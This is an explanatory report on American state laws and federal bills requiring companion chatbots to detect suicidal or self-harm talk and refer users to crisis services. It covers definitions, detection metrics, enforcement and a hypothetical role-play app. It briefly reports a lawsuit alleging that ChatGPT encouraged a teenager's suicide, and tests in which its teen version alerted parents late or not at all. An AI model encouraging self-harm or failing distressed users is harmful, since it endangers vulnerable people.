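# Crisis protocols in companion chatbots: what the law requires and how compliance is checked

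## What companion chatbots and crisis protocols are, and why legislatures acted

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and sustains a relationship with its user across sessions. On apps such as Character.AI and Replika, the user talks with a character that plays a friend, a partner or a confidant. A crisis protocol is the procedure that the company behind the chatbot, called the operator, uses to detect and respond to signs that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws requiring such a protocol. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared these laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all twelve share a core duty for operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service or another mental health resource. Most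 of the laws make this a condition of offering the chatbot in the state.

### Companions, customer-service bots and general assistants

The operator of a companion chatbot sells a continuing relationship, while an exchange with a customer-service bot ends once the customer has an answer, such as where a parcel is or what a bill means. Lawmakers treat the two products differently because people tell a confidant things they would not tell a help desk. All of the twelve laws except Hawaii's exempt bots that serve business purposes or some other narrow function, such as a limited feature in a video game.

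General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are harder to classify. Their makers offer them for writing, study and programming, but many users come back every night to talk about being lonely. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey report from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media, counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions whenever teenagers used them that way, regardless of what their makers intended. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions.

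The statutes mostly define their scope by the product's features. According to Tobey and colleagues, most cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that covers any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which on its face includes a general assistant.

The boundary matters because some of the most serious disclosures happen outside companion apps. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a general assistant about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. In March 2026, the World Health Organization published the conclusions of an expert workshop. According to *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, the participants wanted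 policy to cover all generative AI, including products not designed for mental health.

### One crisis protocol from start to finish

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. These range from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with the intent to carry it out, and the two extremes need quite different responses. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without a wish to die.

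A user might talk with the same chatbot most evenings for a month, then write one night that everyone would be better off without them. The message doesn't mention suicide or a plan, but a friend would probably still hear it as a warning. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of what ChatGPT does in such cases, so its procedure is the example here, though ChatGPT is a general assistant and other operators arrange the steps differently.

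The first step is detection, in which a classifier, a program that scores a message or a whole conversation for risk, flags anything above the operator's threshold. Explicit statements are easy to catch. OpenAI also tries to detect indirect signals and signs that add up only over several messages, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In the example, the rest of the protocol depends on this step, because a classifier that looks only for the word "suicide" would miss the message.

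The operator can train the model to respond differently to signs of distress, or hand the conversation to another model. OpenAI does both. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By OpenAI's account, these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The company also trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm.

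The next step is the crisis referral, a message or link that directs the user to a crisis service. In the United States this is usually the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which anyone can call or text at any hour. A trained counselor listens, asks about immediate danger and helps the person plan how to stay safe and whom to turn to next. ChatGPT displays the helpline for the user's country. Many protocols end here, and the user decides whether to contact the service.

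Some operators add escalation, a stronger step after the referral or in place of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out one version for adults:

1. The user nominates another adult in advance, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT displays a notice that OpenAI may alert this contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first.
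3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short email, text or in-app message. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but contains no chat details.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. The adult feature is optional and helps only those who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) pointed out that setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Of the twelve state laws, only Colorado's, Georgia's and Oregon's require an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs of risk.

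### Words for what a detection system gets right and wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well the first step works. Sensitivity is the share of truly at-risk conversations that the classifier flags. If 100 conversations in a week carry real risk and the classifier flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. The other 20 are missed cases, and the people in them may get no referral at all. Specificity is the share of conversations without risk that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Examples include a novelist working on a sad chapter or a student writing an essay on suicide prevention.

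Referral accuracy is the share of conversations with a crisis message that carried real risk. If the chatbot shows the message in 200 conversations and 80 of them carried real risk, referral accuracy is 40%. Statisticians call this share positive predictive value. Engineers call it "precision" when it is measured among flagged conversations, and they call sensitivity "recall."

An operator cannot maximize all of these at once, because a lower threshold catches more people at risk but also interrupts more people who are fine. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Because real risk is rare among all conversations, even a very accurate classifier can flag more safe conversations than dangerous ones. None of the four numbers measures whether a person who saw the referral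 contacted the crisis line.

### How many people use chatbots this way

Survey estimates of how many young people use companion chatbots range from about one in ten to more than three in four, mostly because the questions are worded differently. In its 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, Common Sense Media found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The organization's newest national figures, published in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), come from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In that survey, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of the 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular services officially require users to be 13. The second survey counted chatbots of every kind,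 so the difference between 72% and 77% does not show a rise.

The figures are much lower for narrower questions. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 had used a chatbot for casual conversation. Courthouse News reported from the same survey that 12% had used one for emotional support, compared with 57% who had used one to look for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reported that one in five of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 used AI for emotional needs.

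The Jed Foundation, a mental health group that works with schools, surveyed more than 5,500 American middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. Just over one in ten said they talked to AI for companionship, but nearly three in five had used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely (*JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence*). This difference matters for crisis protocols because students who don't think of AI as a companion may still turn to a chatbot when they are distressed. All the students attended schools enrolled in the foundation's programs, so the shares may not hold nationally.

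OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but crisis protocols exist for atypical users, and 2% of a very large user base is still many people.

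### How many show signs of suicidal planning

The figure that journalists and advocates quote most also comes from OpenAI, which estimated on 27 October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A second estimate is that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. It is not directly comparable to the first because it counts messages instead of people and includes vaguer signs.

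ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. More than a million people talked to it about suicide each week, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Multiplying the number of users by the share who did so gives 1.2 million. By October 2026 the service had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If all of them used it weekly and the share had stayed the same, the number would now be 1.8 million, but neither condition is certain. In September 2026, NPR still used the 2025 data to report a figure of more than a million.

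The estimate is also uncertain because OpenAI produced it with its own detection tools, which miss some cases and wrongly flag others. At rates this low, a small change in method changes the total a lot, and the company warned that its numbers might change materially as its methods improved. The figures also describe ChatGPT, a general assistant. People who come to Character.AI or Replika for a relationship may disclose suicidal thoughts more or less often, and we can't tell which from the ChatGPT data. Even if the true number were several times smaller, it would still be hundreds of thousands of people a week.

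### Why legislatures acted, and when

Lawmakers acted without proof that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts, and research has not established this so far. In the Jed Foundation's data, students who used AI while in emotional distress more often reported poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's research lead, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens mental health or whether students already in distress turn to AI (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that preliminary data from other researchers point to an effect in both directions.

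Either reading supports requiring a crisis protocol. If distressed people seek out chatbots, operators receive a disproportionate share of disclosures about suicide, including some that nobody else has heard. A duty to refer those users to help then makes sense even if the chatbot did nothing to cause their distress. If chatbots also deepen the distress, the need is greater, but a referral alone may be too weak a remedy. But a series of deaths and the lawsuits that followed made the issue politically urgent.

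- 2024: Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, dies by suicide after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sues the company.
- August 2025: The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sues OpenAI in California. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life.
- September 2025: OpenAI announces that it has begun to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, and previews further protections for teenagers.
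- October 2025: OpenAI publishes its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.
- November 2025: New York's companion chatbot law takes effect.
- 1 January 2026: California's law takes effect. Hawaii's follows later in the year.
- May 2026: OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact for adults.
- August 2026: Colorado's attorney general proposes rules to accompany that state's law. OpenAI begins to roll out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and limits on sensitive topics.
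- October 2026: Common Sense Media reports that in its tests ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replies that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls became active; Common Sense Media answers that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.
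- 1 January 2027: The next state laws take effect, out of nine due in the course of the year.

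## Finding which American state laws apply and what they require

For each state, an operator has to establish whether the law covers its product and users, what the crisis protocol must do, whether the operator must publish it, and who can enforce these requirements. The answers often depend on single words, so the operator should work from the statutes and use summaries only to find the relevant provisions.

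The summaries disagree even on simple points. Tobey and colleagues wrote that, apart from Oregon's law, only Hawaii's refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. But California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, has the same requirement. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) applies the phrase to detection, and Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group, described the protocols in Colorado's bill as evidence-based too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) lists California and Washington as providing statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a court can award without proof of how much the victim lost. Washington is apparently a mistake for Oregon. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) reports that Oregon's act provides $1,000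 per violation and that Washington's provides no such sum.

In the table below, "relationship" marks laws limited to bots that sustain a relationship, and "conversation" marks the five laws worded more broadly to cover bots that simulate human conversation. "See act" means that an operator should check the state's own text on that point.

| State and act | In effect | Bots covered | Trigger | Required response | Publication | Penalty or damages | Private right of action |
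|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 Nov 2025 | Relationship, with three listed behaviors | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address; crisis referral | None | Up to $15,000 a day | None in the act |
| California, SB 243 | 1 Jan 2026 | Relationship | Suicidal ideation, suicide, self-harm | Prevent harmful content; crisis referral | Protocol details | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes |
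| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 2026 | Relationship; no business exemption | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Crisis referral; evidence-based measurement | See act | See act | See act |
| Colorado, HB26-1263 | 1 Jan 2027 | Conversation | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Crisis referral; escalation; prevent harmful content | See act | $1,000 per violation in an earlier bill text | See act |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | 2027 | Conversation | Also harm to others or imminent violence | Crisis referral | See act | See act | See act |
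| Georgia | 2027 | Relationship | Also self-harm related to eating disorders | Crisis referral; escalation | See act | See act | See act |
| Idaho, SB 1297 | 1 July 2027 | Conversation | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Crisis referral | See act | See act | See act |
| Iowa, SF 2417 | 2027 | Conversation | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Crisis referral | See act | See act | See act |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | 1 July 2027 | Conversation | Suicidal ideation, self-harm | Crisis referral | See act | See act | See act |
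| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 Jan 2027 | Relationship, with three listed behaviors | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Evidence-based detection; 988 referral with link; further intervention; prevent harmful content | Protocol details and annual report | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes |
| Rhode Island, S 2195 | 2027 | Relationship | Also harm to others or imminent violence | Crisis referral | See act | See act | See act |
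| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 Jan 2027 | Relationship | Also eating disorders | Crisis referral; prevent harmful content | Protocol details and referral count | Actual damages, which a court may triple | Yes |

The dates for Idaho and Nebraska come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The additional triggers in Connecticut, Georgia and Rhode Island come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

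### Does the law cover the product?

California defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. The definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across interactions. It doesn't depend on how the operator markets the product, so a general assistant may well fall within it.

New York and Oregon define a companion chatbot by how it behaves. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which created Article 47 of the General Business Law, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking emotional questions the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's list is nearly identical. Both laws join the items with "and", so on a literal reading a bot must meet every item to be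 covered. An operator could try to avoid New York's law by stopping its characters from asking unprompted questions, even though users would still confide in them. The same change would help much less in California, because the bot could still sustain a relationship.

Colorado's wording is broader, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers only systems that "primarily" simulate human conversation. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product primarily writes, searches or codes, but that argument is weak because people operate the product by chatting with it.

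The exemptions also differ in ways that matter:

- **Business tools.** California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, productivity and similar purposes. New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, which gives a general assistant a better argument there. In Washington, according to Mayer Brown (2026), the business exemption depends on the bot not sustaining a relationship and producing output likely to stir the user's emotions.
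- **Video games.** California and Oregon exempt game characters only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm or other matters outside the game. New York has no exemption for games.
- **Smart speakers.** Oregon exempts stand-alone voice assistants outright. California does so only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to provoke an emotional response.

A product that offers therapy or presents itself as a therapist faces a separate group of laws. Tobey and colleagues counted at least eight. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed the first three, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Colorado also regulates how psychotherapists use AI. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions*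 (2026), a psychotherapist generally can't let an AI system conduct therapeutic communication with a client on its own. An operator may therefore have to maintain a crisis protocol under one law and avoid therapeutic claims under another.

### Does the law cover the user?

The crisis duty protects adults as well as children. New York's law covers anyone who uses an AI companion for personal purposes within the state, and California's and Oregon's laws apply to whoever makes the product available to users in those states. An operator based elsewhere, such as in Texas or London, is not exempt. An operator that can't reliably tell where its users are will probably find it easier to run one protocol for everyone.

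All the laws in the table except New York's and Rhode Island's add duties toward minors, such as blocking sexual content and discouraging emotional dependence. As originally passed, SB 243 applied these duties when the operator knew that a user was a minor. Oregon's also apply when the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia go further and require operators to estimate age, although Georgia does so only where the effort is proportionate to the risk that minors reach sexually explicit features. Under Oregon's crisis protocol, operators may refer a user identified as under 25 to a youthline, an accredited peer-support service for young people, instead of the 988 lifeline.

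Connecticut bars operators from offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most other states require reasonable measures against harmful output, so an operator whose bot fails can defend itself by showing what precautions it took. In Connecticut it would also have to explain why it could not have foreseen the failure. A test that produced harmful output could be used against the operator, since it would show that the operator knew the bot was capable of it. After such a test, the safe course is to keep minors off the product until the operator has fixed the fault.

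Connecticut's list of harmful interactions includes offering mental health services to minors, with narrow exceptions. This makes it harder to design a response to a distressed teenager, because a long, supportive conversation may resemble such a service. A short referral carries less legal risk but may help the teenager less.

California considered the same approach in 2025. The legislature's *AB 1064* would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation or violence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

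### What must the protocol do?

*Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without "a protocol to take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" and self-harm. The protocol must include detection and a notification that refers the user to a crisis service. California prohibits an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol for preventing the production" of content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. That protocol must include a referral if the user expresses such thoughts.

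New York's wording begins with the user's messages, while that of California's SB 243 begins with the chatbot's replies. SB 243 does not list detection as a separate step in its core duty, but an operator needs some way to recognize users who express suicidal thoughts in order to refer them to crisis services.

Both states require the operator to have a protocol, but neither expressly requires it to work every time. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 at-risk conversations. If the law required the operator to catch every one, each of the 20 missed cases would be a breach. New York requires reasonable efforts, so 80% might be enough if the operator chose its method carefully and kept improving it. It might not be enough if the operator knew that the classifier missed a common phrasing and did nothing about it.

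SB 243 itself contains a duty of the other type. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is artificial. A regulator can check this by opening the app, and if the notice is missing, a good procedure for displaying notices doesn't excuse the operator.

A plaintiff in California could still argue that a missing notification is itself a violation, because the protocol must work "by providing a notification" when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. The damages clause gives this some support. It awards money "per violation", which would be odd if the only possible violation were having no protocol. But the clause also covers the law's other duties, so its wording doesn't settle the matter.

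Other states come closer to requiring performance. Washington requires operators to "implement and maintain" a protocol, according to LexBlog, so a policy that nobody put into practice would plainly not comply. Oregon requires a protocol "that prevents the provision of content" encouraging suicide or self-harm. An operator whose chatbot produced such content would have trouble claiming that its protocol met that requirement.

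#### Evidence-based methods

The phrase "evidence-based methods" applies to different tasks in Oregon's and California's laws. In Oregon, it applies to how the operator detects suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent in what users write, and so directly to the classifier. In California, it applies to "measuring suicidal ideation" and appears in the section on annual reports. Those reports begin on 1 July 2027, but the clause on methods has no starting date of its own, so a cautious operator would treat it as in force since January 2026.

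Neither California's nor Oregon's act defines "evidence-based", sets a minimum sensitivity, or names an approved scale or test. A hastily built keyword list would be hard to defend as evidence-based, but the operator has to justify whatever method it uses, with validation data if it has them.

#### When the user continues after a referral

Oregon's law also requires the chatbot to provide "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal or self-harm thoughts after the referral. The operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how to intervene. Showing the same helpline card again would be unlikely to qualify. The chatbot might ask whether the person is in immediate danger or offer to connect them to a counselor at once, but the law doesn't require either step, and it doesn't require a human to join the conversation.

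The clinical standard applies to how the operator designs this step. To show compliance, an operator would want to record which clinicians it consulted, what guidance they relied on and why it adopted or rejected their advice. A psychologist's general endorsement letter would be weak evidence if it didn't cover what happens after the referral.

Colorado and Georgia require escalation for repeated or severe signs of risk, so the procedure should apply at once if a user's first message describes a plan and an intention to act tonight. Oregon's clause applies only when the user continues after the referral, although it does not prevent an operator from acting sooner. In Colorado, the referral must go to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line and not to law enforcement, according to PRIA's *HB26-1263* (2026).

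### Must the operator publish the protocol?

Article 47 does not require operators to publish anything about their protocols. California already requires operators to publish details of the protocol on their websites, and Oregon will from January 2027. Washington requires operators to publish the details on websites and apps, along with the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. California, Colorado and Oregon also require annual reports.

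The California and Oregon acts do not define the "details" of a protocol that an operator must publish. A promise to take safety seriously contains no details, but an operator has reasons to withhold some, such as the exact phrases or thresholds that trigger a flag, because some users would use them to avoid being flagged. A reasonable account would describe what the system looks for, what the user then sees and what happens if the danger continues. Users, journalists and plaintiffs can compare the published protocol with the chatbot's behavior, so an operator that changes its protocol should update the page the same day.

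### Who can enforce the law?

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek a court order and civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund. The attorney general can act before anyone is harmed, and even when an operator is about to break the law but has not yet done so.

California's SB 243 gives a private right of action to anyone who suffers injury in fact, meaning a concrete harm to that person. They can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A user who only notices that the operator has published no protocol may have no case. SB 243 sets no civil penalty for the state to collect, but it leaves other laws in force, so a prosecutor may be able to bring a case under one of those.

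Oregon's remedy is similar. As Morgan Lewis pointed out, the state's act doesn't define a "violation", and a plaintiff could try to claim $1,000 for each instance of noncompliance. If a chatbot ignores five suicidal messages in one evening, the minimum award could be $1,000 or $5,000. Across many users, that difference could determine whether lawyers find a class action worth bringing.

Washington treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general and injured users can sue, and a court may triple a user's actual damages. The law sets no minimum award, so a user with a small or hard-to-prove loss has less reason to sue than in California or Oregon.

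An earlier bill text from the Colorado General Assembly made violations a deceptive trade practice, enforceable by the attorney general, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Operators should check the signed act before relying on that figure. The final fiscal note by the legislature's nonpartisan staff, *HB 26-1263* (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2026), projected only a minimal increase in state workload, which suggests the state isn't planning for many investigations.

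### What California and New York added in autumn 2026

The two newest laws come from states already on the list, and no thirteenth state seems to have enacted one since September 2026. Arizona's legislature passed a bill earlier in the year, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it.

Newsom signed California's new law, SB 1119, on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the teenager whose family sued OpenAI. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's crisis protocol for users of all ages and adds a stronger one for children from 1 July 2027. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, gives the California law's number as SB 3001, which is Hawaii's.

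Under the new protocol, the operator must give a child timely support with a clear crisis referral. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline.

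The bill lets an operator choose the helpline connection instead of notifying a parent, although in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote it described the duty as requiring notice to a parent. The duty also applies only if the operator itself determines that the threat is credible and imminent, so a company that never assesses imminence might never trigger it.

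Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must then preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. This applies whether or not the accounts were linked.

The law also requires risk assessments, independent audits and protective default settings. Unless a parent changes these settings, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to another, with some allowance for users aged 16 and 17, and a session may last no longer than an hour. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, can sue for damages. Unlike SB 243, the new law sets no $1,000 minimum award.

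Adam's Law deletes SB 243's existing duties toward known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. California acts normally take effect on the 1 January after signing, but the replacement protections start on 1 July 2027. On that timetable, most of the special protections for minors will be missing for six months. The general crisis protocol will still cover them during that time.

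New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) leaves Article 47 unchanged and adds Article 48, which prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Article 48 applies much more broadly than Article 47, covering generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, including general assistants. The prohibited features include output that promotes or facilitates suicide, and claims that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

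New York's restriction on one of the twelve features could complicate crisis detection. A chatbot used by a minor must not use information about the user's mental health from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. Yet a week of increasingly hopeless conversations may be a clearer warning than any one message. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe, but the text of New York's does not. The attorney general can make rules under the new article and could clarify whether a separate safety classifier may use the history.

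Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She also said that other states could copy either California's or New York's approach when their legislatures reconvene in 2027 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

### How companies and lawmakers fought over the exemptions

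Several limits in the California laws came from bargaining. While SB 243 was before the Legislature, amendments exempted smart speakers and video games and replaced third-party audits with self-reporting, so operators don't need an outsider to check their protocols. Some of the bill's supporters withdrew their backing because of these changes.

Before the veto, lawmakers also narrowed AB 1064 to companion chatbots that could foreseeably do the most serious harm, removing provisions and types of application that had drawn opposition. Newsom's veto shows that narrowing the bill did not remove the objection to banning a product for what it might be capable of.

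In 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Child safety advocates and other groups criticized both the measure and the attempt to bypass the normal legislative process, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119. The two organizations then dropped the measure, and lawmakers built on its framework in writing the bill. The final law restored independent audits, but only for child safety, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

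In Colorado the argument was over how much an operator must do. The act requires "technically feasible" measures to prevent certain outputs to minors, while an earlier summary on Bill Sponsor said "reasonable technically feasible measures". Without the word "reasonable", an operator has less room to object that a feasible safeguard costs too much. Healthier Colorado, a campaign group, argued that the standard depends only on whether a system can do something, whatever the cost, and that companies don't get to decide this for themselves. A court might allow more room for practical limits.

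### A role-play app in New York, California and Oregon

A hypothetical small company has an app that lets people talk with fantasy characters. One character, a knight, remembers that a user had an exam last week, messages her in the evening to ask why she sounded sad, and will talk about her real life for as long as she likes. The company calls the app a game and has users in all three states.

The California, New York and Oregon laws all cover the app. Its knight has the features that New York and Oregon list, which are memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue, and it can clearly sustain a relationship under California's definition. Calling the app a game doesn't exempt it, because the knight can discuss mental health and other subjects outside the story. If the company stopped the knight from asking unprompted emotional questions, it could argue that the New York and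 Oregon laws no longer apply, but it would still need a protocol in California.

The company already needs a protocol for its New York and California users, and must meet Oregon's requirements from 1 January 2027. It could build one protocol for all three states. The protocol would detect risk with a method the company can defend as evidence-based, block content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and display the 988 number with a link. For users who continue, it would add a further step designed with clinicians. The company would publish the details on its website, as California and Oregon require.

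Role-play makes detection harder. A user may write that her character wants to die because the story calls for it, or because she finds it easier to express her own suicidal thoughts through a character. None of the three laws has an exception for fiction. If the company ignored everything said in character, it would miss most of what its users write and could hardly claim to have made the reasonable efforts that New York requires.

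Suppose an update in March 2027 disables the referrals for ten days. New York's attorney general could seek up to $150,000 without having to show that a user was harmed. In California and Oregon, injured users could sue for their actual losses or the statutory minimum. The company's best defense in New York and California would be that it had a sound protocol and the update was an isolated mistake. To support that defense, it would need test records from before the update and evidence of how quickly it noticed the fault.

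The company must also decide by January whether to let minors in New York use the app. A knight who claims to have feelings and a friendship with the user has several of the features that Article 48 prohibits for minors. To keep the knight as he is for adults, the company would have to check the age of every New York user. Under the law's default rules, having users tick a box to declare that they are over 18 isn't enough.

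## Federal proposals in the United States and rules in other countries

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring chatbot operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Five bills would create such a duty or penalize operators whose chatbots push users toward self-harm. The bills would mainly protect minors, while the state laws also cover adults. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

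| Bill | Last major step | Main provisions on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE BOTs Act, part of the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | House passed it on 29 June 2026 | Hotline information when a minor raises suicide |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in August 2026 | Crisis referral for minors; notice to parents with a family account |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 | No AI companions for minors; criminal penalties for inducing self-harm |
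| CHAT Act 2.0 | Senators introduced it in July 2026 | Published detection and referral protocol; notice to parents |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Senators introduced it in June 2026 | Documented crisis protocol; notice to parents; yearly independent audit |

### What the federal bills would require

The CHAT Act 2.0 most resembles the state laws. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported its introduction on 30 July. The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026) would require operators of companionship chatbots to publish "evidence-based protocols" for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring minors to 988 and other crisis services, and to make their chatbots follow those protocols.

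The same bill would forbid the chatbot from providing "crisis counseling or de-escalation services" to a minor, but it defines neither term. A chatbot that asks a frightened teenager whether she is safe right now might be providing de-escalation services. Oregon's law, by contrast, requires a further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. An operator could probably comply with both by connecting the teenager to a human counselor.

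The operator would also have to notify a parent "without unreasonable delay" whenever a minor expresses suicidal ideation, which the bill defines as any dialogue expressing thoughts of self-harm or suicide. A single message from a 16-year-old saying she has thought about hurting herself would trigger the notice. Unlike California's Adam's Law, the bill makes no exception for a child whose parents are the source of the danger.

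The CHAT Act would bar companionship chatbots from remembering earlier conversations with minors but let operators keep the information they need to comply. A classifier could therefore use earlier conversations, whereas New York's new restriction on memory may prevent this. The bill covers chatbots whose primary purpose is companionship, therapeutic communication or education, and exempts productivity and research tools, so it may not apply to general assistants. Minors could use therapy chatbots only under a licensed professional's supervision.

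The U.S. Senate's CHATBOT Act (*Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act*, 2026) began as a bill about parental control. As introduced in April, it would have required a family account for children under 13 and parental consent for teenagers. Parents with a family account could have read a full record of the conversations. This access might reassure parents, but teenagers who know about it may be less willing to disclose anything.

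The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill by voice vote. In remarks published in *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said companies would have to refer suicidal children and teenagers to crisis resources and notify the parents of users connected to a family account. If family accounts remain optional for teenagers, as in the original bill, a teenager who doesn't have one could receive the referral without their parents being notified.

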